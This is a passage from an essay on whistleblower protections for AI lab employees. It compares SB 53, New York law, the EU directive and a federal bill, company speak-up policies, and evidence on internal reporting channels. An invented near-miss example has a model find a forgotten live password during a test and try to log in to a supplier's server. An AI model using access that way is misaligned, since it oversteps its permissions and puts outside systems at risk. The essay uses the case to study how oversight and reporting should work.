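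Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also provide an anonymous internal reporting process. Unlike with many company hotlines, the company must update the person who reported every month on its investigation and response, and must share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. It does not have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it. A warning about poor monitoring, like the one two OpenAI employees emailed to executives, would have to reach the directors within about three months if someone sent it through this process and it met the law's conditions.

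Reports to the attorney general are exempt from California's public records law, so a journalist cannot obtain them through a records request. The attorney general may still pass them to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The exemption doesn't cover the lab's own copy, and Comair's pilots found the same gap in the protection of their safety reports.

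In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) credits the law with protecting internal reports and requiring companies to tell staff about their rights. Nobody outside the government can yet say whether employees use it. The attorney general must publish anonymized, aggregated information each year, starting in 2027.

### New York and Europe

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. It helps whistleblowers mainly by creating more duties whose violation they can report. Their protection comes from New York's general labor law, which covers employees, former employees and many contractors. That law protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if the employer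 has broken no law. Employees must usually try to tell the employer before going to a public body, except in cases such as imminent danger.

The European Union's 2019 whistleblowing directive protects a wider group of people, including employees, contractors, job applicants, shareholders and colleagues who help someone report. Since August 2, 2026, it has applied to violations of the AI Act. Whoever receives a report must normally acknowledge it within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six in some cases. The directive also protects people who go public if the authorities failed to act in time, or if the danger is imminent.

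In November 2025 the AI Office opened an online tool where people can report suspected violations securely and anonymously, and exchange messages with officials afterward. A researcher in San Francisco can use it, but European law probably could not stop an American employer from firing them. SB 53 would not protect them either, because it doesn't list the AI Office as a recipient.

The directive does not cover Google DeepMind's London staff, because Britain left the EU before the deadline for adopting it. A 1998 British law protects workers who disclose dangers to health or safety and voids any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure. The law would override the non-disparagement agreement that some DeepMind staff object to, but only for disclosures that meet its conditions.

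### The federal bill

Congress has not passed an equivalent. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in May 2025, and the Senate sent it to its health and labor committee. Twenty-two groups later wrote in support. Grassley's office said that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements have a chilling effect on people who want to report (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*).

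In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Senate Democrats blocked the bill in July over the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but the Senate had only a committee's draft (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). The whistleblower protections do not appear to have become law by early December. If they are not enacted before the current Congress ends in January, senators will have to reintroduce them.

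Other bills could help whistleblowers. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026), a discussion draft, would forbid retaliation against them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three newer proposals to regulate advanced AI, none of which would override stronger state laws. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Staff could then raise a concern with an official they already knew, but they might also speak less freely when evaluators were around.

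### Who and what the laws leave out

| Law | Who is protected | Must the company have broken a law? | Outside recipients | Is going public protected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees who work on serious safety risks | No, if the danger is catastrophic | State attorney general, federal authorities | No |
| New York labor law | Employees, former employees, many contractors | No, if the danger is substantial and specific | Public bodies | No |
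| EU directive | Almost anyone who learns of a violation through work | Usually | National and EU authorities | As a last resort or in an emergency |
| Federal bill, not yet law | Employees, former employees, contractors | No, but the company must have failed to respond appropriately | Regulators, the US attorney general, Congress | No |

Disclosures about dangerous but lawful conduct are the hardest to protect, because AI law is new and many risky decisions don't violate it. The federal bill would cover reports of a "substantial and specific" danger, a phrase that courts have interpreted for decades in cases about government employees, but only if the company failed "to appropriately respond" to the danger. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, object that no other federal whistleblower law contains this condition.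 An employer could cite any response, however weak, to argue that the employee had no protection.

Their objection is strong because a researcher who reports three odd runs usually can't know what managers did about them, especially if the managers discussed it in a channel the researcher can't read. The condition has a sensible purpose, to give the company a chance to fix the danger, but New York achieves this more clearly by asking the employee to tell the employer first.

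The federal bill covers contractors but does not clearly cover people at outside evaluation organizations, who often test a model under a partnership with the lab while employed elsewhere. Gitau and colleagues would cover anyone a developer gives access to under a written agreement, and would protect organizations as well as individuals. Protecting organizations matters because a lab that dislikes what an evaluator reports would probably end the evaluator's access rather than get a particular person fired.

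No American law in the table protects a lab employee for talking to an outside researcher. One of the researchers OpenAI dismissed says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, so he may have lost his job because of this gap. Lawmakers could add approved evaluators to the list of people who can receive protected disclosures. Protecting conversations with any outside researcher would be riskier, because an employee could then pass model secrets to a friend and claim it was safety research.

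Remedies designed for ordinary jobs may also do little for lab staff. The bill offers reinstatement and double back pay, but much of a senior researcher's pay comes in shares, and Gitau and colleagues say the case law on unvested shares is unsettled. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, though the company later backed down. An employee on a work visa could lose the right to stay in the country, and the bill doesn't address that threat.

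### What the companies promise

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, after a public row over its nondisclosure agreements. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* found that the policy offers few specific protections and that its reporting channels run through OpenAI's legal team, which would defend the company if a concern led to a lawsuit. In December 2025 Anthropic was about to publish its own policy. Neither Meta nor Google's parent, Alphabet, answered when Transformer asked whether they would publish one.

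Both are listed companies, so federal law already requires them to give employees a confidential, anonymous way to raise concerns about accounting. SB 53 now requires large developers to have a similar channel for catastrophic risk. The remaining differences between companies are how much they promise beyond the legal minimum and how easily outsiders can check.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' published safety frameworks on 65 criteria, including speak-up culture.

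| Company | Speak-up score | What the framework promised |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90% | Anonymous reports to a named officer, protection from retaliation, and a route to directors if the report concerns that officer |
| OpenAI | 25% | A whistleblower policy, but no commitment against retaliation |
| Google DeepMind | Probably 10% or less | Little or nothing |
| Meta | Probably 10% or less | Little or nothing |

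G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, also scored 90 percent, and Microsoft and xAI scored 75 percent. The two low scores are inferred. Stelling and colleagues write that eight of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or lower, but that count seems to include OpenAI, which they scored at 25 percent.

Only Anthropic promised not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage staff from publicly raising safety concerns. This promise addresses what DeepMind employees complain about, and a company that doesn't want to silence people gives up little by making it.

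The scores measure written commitments, and a company may treat its staff better or worse than its framework suggests. OpenAI's framework may score badly partly because the details are in a separate policy. Staff would learn more from how many concerns a channel received, how long each took to resolve and how many led to a change. Karl Koch, founder of the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders at AI companies, has asked companies to publish these figures. OpenAI had not committed to doing so when Transformer wrote about its policy.

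### Whether internal channels work

The best-known evidence is a 2020 study by Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch in the *Journal of Accounting Research*. They obtained records of more than a million internal reports from NAVEX, which runs hotlines and reporting software for other firms, and compared how heavily employees of US public companies used their systems. Companies with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid smaller settlements.

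In a 2018 summary of the research for *Harvard Business Review*, Stubben and Welch reported that a one standard deviation increase in the use of internal reporting channels was associated with 6.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits over three years and 20.4 percent lower settlement costs. One standard deviation is roughly the difference between a typical company and one with more reports than five-sixths of the others.

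These are associations, and good management is the obvious alternative explanation. A company whose managers listen will probably receive more reports and give people fewer reasons to sue, even if the hotline achieves nothing. Stubben and Welch adjusted for differences between companies, but nobody can fully measure whether managers listen. Every company in the data had bought a reporting system, so the study can't show what happens when a company installs its first one.

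Stubben and Welch found that companies with more reports had fewer lawsuits. If the number of reports simply reflected the amount of wrongdoing, those companies should have had more lawsuits, so the result is decent evidence that a busy hotline isn't a bad sign. It is much weaker evidence about AI safety, because hotline reports mostly concern things like harassment, discrimination and theft, which employees can recognize without running another experiment.

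Fraud investigators also rely heavily on people who speak up. In the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' 2024 survey of fraud cases, tips uncovered 43 percent of the cases, far more than any other method, and about half the tips came from employees. The comparison with AI labs is imperfect, because people who commit fraud hide it, while a lab may overlook a danger that nobody is trying to hide.

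The Transformer article reports that almost all of the many whistleblowers its author has worked with tried an official channel before approaching the media or legislators. This doesn't show that internal channels usually fail, because reporters rarely meet people whose employer fixed the problem. It does suggest that when a company ignores concerns raised through its own channel, staff are likely to take them to the press.

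### A near miss, step by step

Suppose an engineer starts an overnight test and forgets to remove a working password from the test environment. The model finds it and tries to log in to a supplier's server. The login fails only because the supplier blocked outside connections that week for unrelated reasons. The engineer discovers this in the morning and removes the password, and could easily tell no one.

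The lab in this invented example has a channel run by two safety officers who don't answer to the engineer's managers:

1. **Intake.** The engineer fills in a form that doesn't record who is logged in. It asks what happened, what prevented harm and whether it could happen again tonight. The engineer receives a random case number.
2. **De-identification.** An officer rewrites the account without the date, the team, the supplier or the engineer's turns of phrase. Only the two officers can open the original.
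3. **Acknowledgment.** Within a day, an officer replies under the case number and asks whether other tests use the same setup file. The engineer logs in with the number and says that they do.
4. **Investigation.** The officers search every test environment for working passwords, without trying to find out who left this one. They find 14 more.
5. **Shared lesson.** All staff receive a short notice explaining that a model found and used a live password, and that software will now check for passwords before each test. The engineer can see that the report achieved something.
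6. **Escalation.** If a model had been using one of those 14 passwords, the officers would have called whoever could stop it, without waiting to finish the investigation. If managers refused to pay for the new check, the case would go to the directors, and then to a regulator if they did nothing either.

SB 53 probably would not protect this engineer unless the lab had broken its own framework, because a failed login is far from catastrophic. The engineer has to rely on the company's promise not to punish an honest mistake.

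### When the details identify the author

Confidential reporting works less well when few people could have written the report. A lab might have 3,000 employees, of whom 60 run the kind of test a report describes. If five of them ran one on the night in question, and only one of those five used the supplier's server mentioned in the report, anyone who learns these details can identify the author, even if the form didn't ask for a name.

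De-identification can protect the engineer from colleagues who read the notice, but the investigators may need the details it removes. If they open the test logs, they will find a username. The officers could wait and combine the case with several similar ones, but that would delay the lesson. Several labs could also pool their reports through an outside organization, so that readers wouldn't know which company was involved. Neither approach helps with an urgent danger that only three people have seen. In a team that small, a credible promise of no punishment matters more than anonymity.

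The earlier sketch of a researcher's decision gives a rough idea of how much identification matters. Take someone for whom offending the employer costs 4 and the expected harm from outside readers is 2.5. Writing in the team's channel is then worth 5 − 4 − 2.5 = −1.5 and speaking up is worth 3 − 4 = −1, so this person says nothing. Suppose an anonymous report has the same 30 percent chance of prompting action as speech, and the author bears both costs only if someone identifies them, with probability q. The report is worth

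3 − 6.5q

A report is worth making if q, the chance that the reporter is identified, is below about 0.46. Someone in a department of 60, where q might be 0.1, would therefore report, while someone in a team of three, where q might be 0.8, would stay silent.

Reporting channels can also fail for reasons unrelated to team size. Officers who report to the legal department may treat each case as a liability to contain. A manager who can't tell which of five people complained may distrust all of them. Staff will also stop using a channel if they never see it change anything, as hospital staff told researchers when asked about their own reporting systems.

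### Why the team still has to talk

For a person who isn't afraid, the ordinary channel is better. If they lose nothing by offending the employer and there is only a 1 percent chance that someone later uses the message against them, a plain post is worth 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 in the same sketch, compared with at most 3 for an anonymous report. The post is worth more because colleagues who know the experiment can respond at once. Someone may recognize the supplier's server or remember a similar run from last month.

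Formal channels also require a person to decide that something is worth reporting. Most useful safety talk happens before that point, when a researcher thinks a result looks odd and wants to know if anyone else has seen it. SB 53 protects people who have "reasonable cause to believe" there is a serious danger, and a researcher often forms that belief only by discussing the odd result with colleagues. If those conversations stop, formal channels will receive fewer well-founded reports.

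The number of reports to an anonymous line would rise if staff became afraid to speak in their own teams, so a high number doesn't show that they feel safe. An overseer could ask how many of the concerns had already come up in ordinary discussion, and why staff chose to report the others anonymously.
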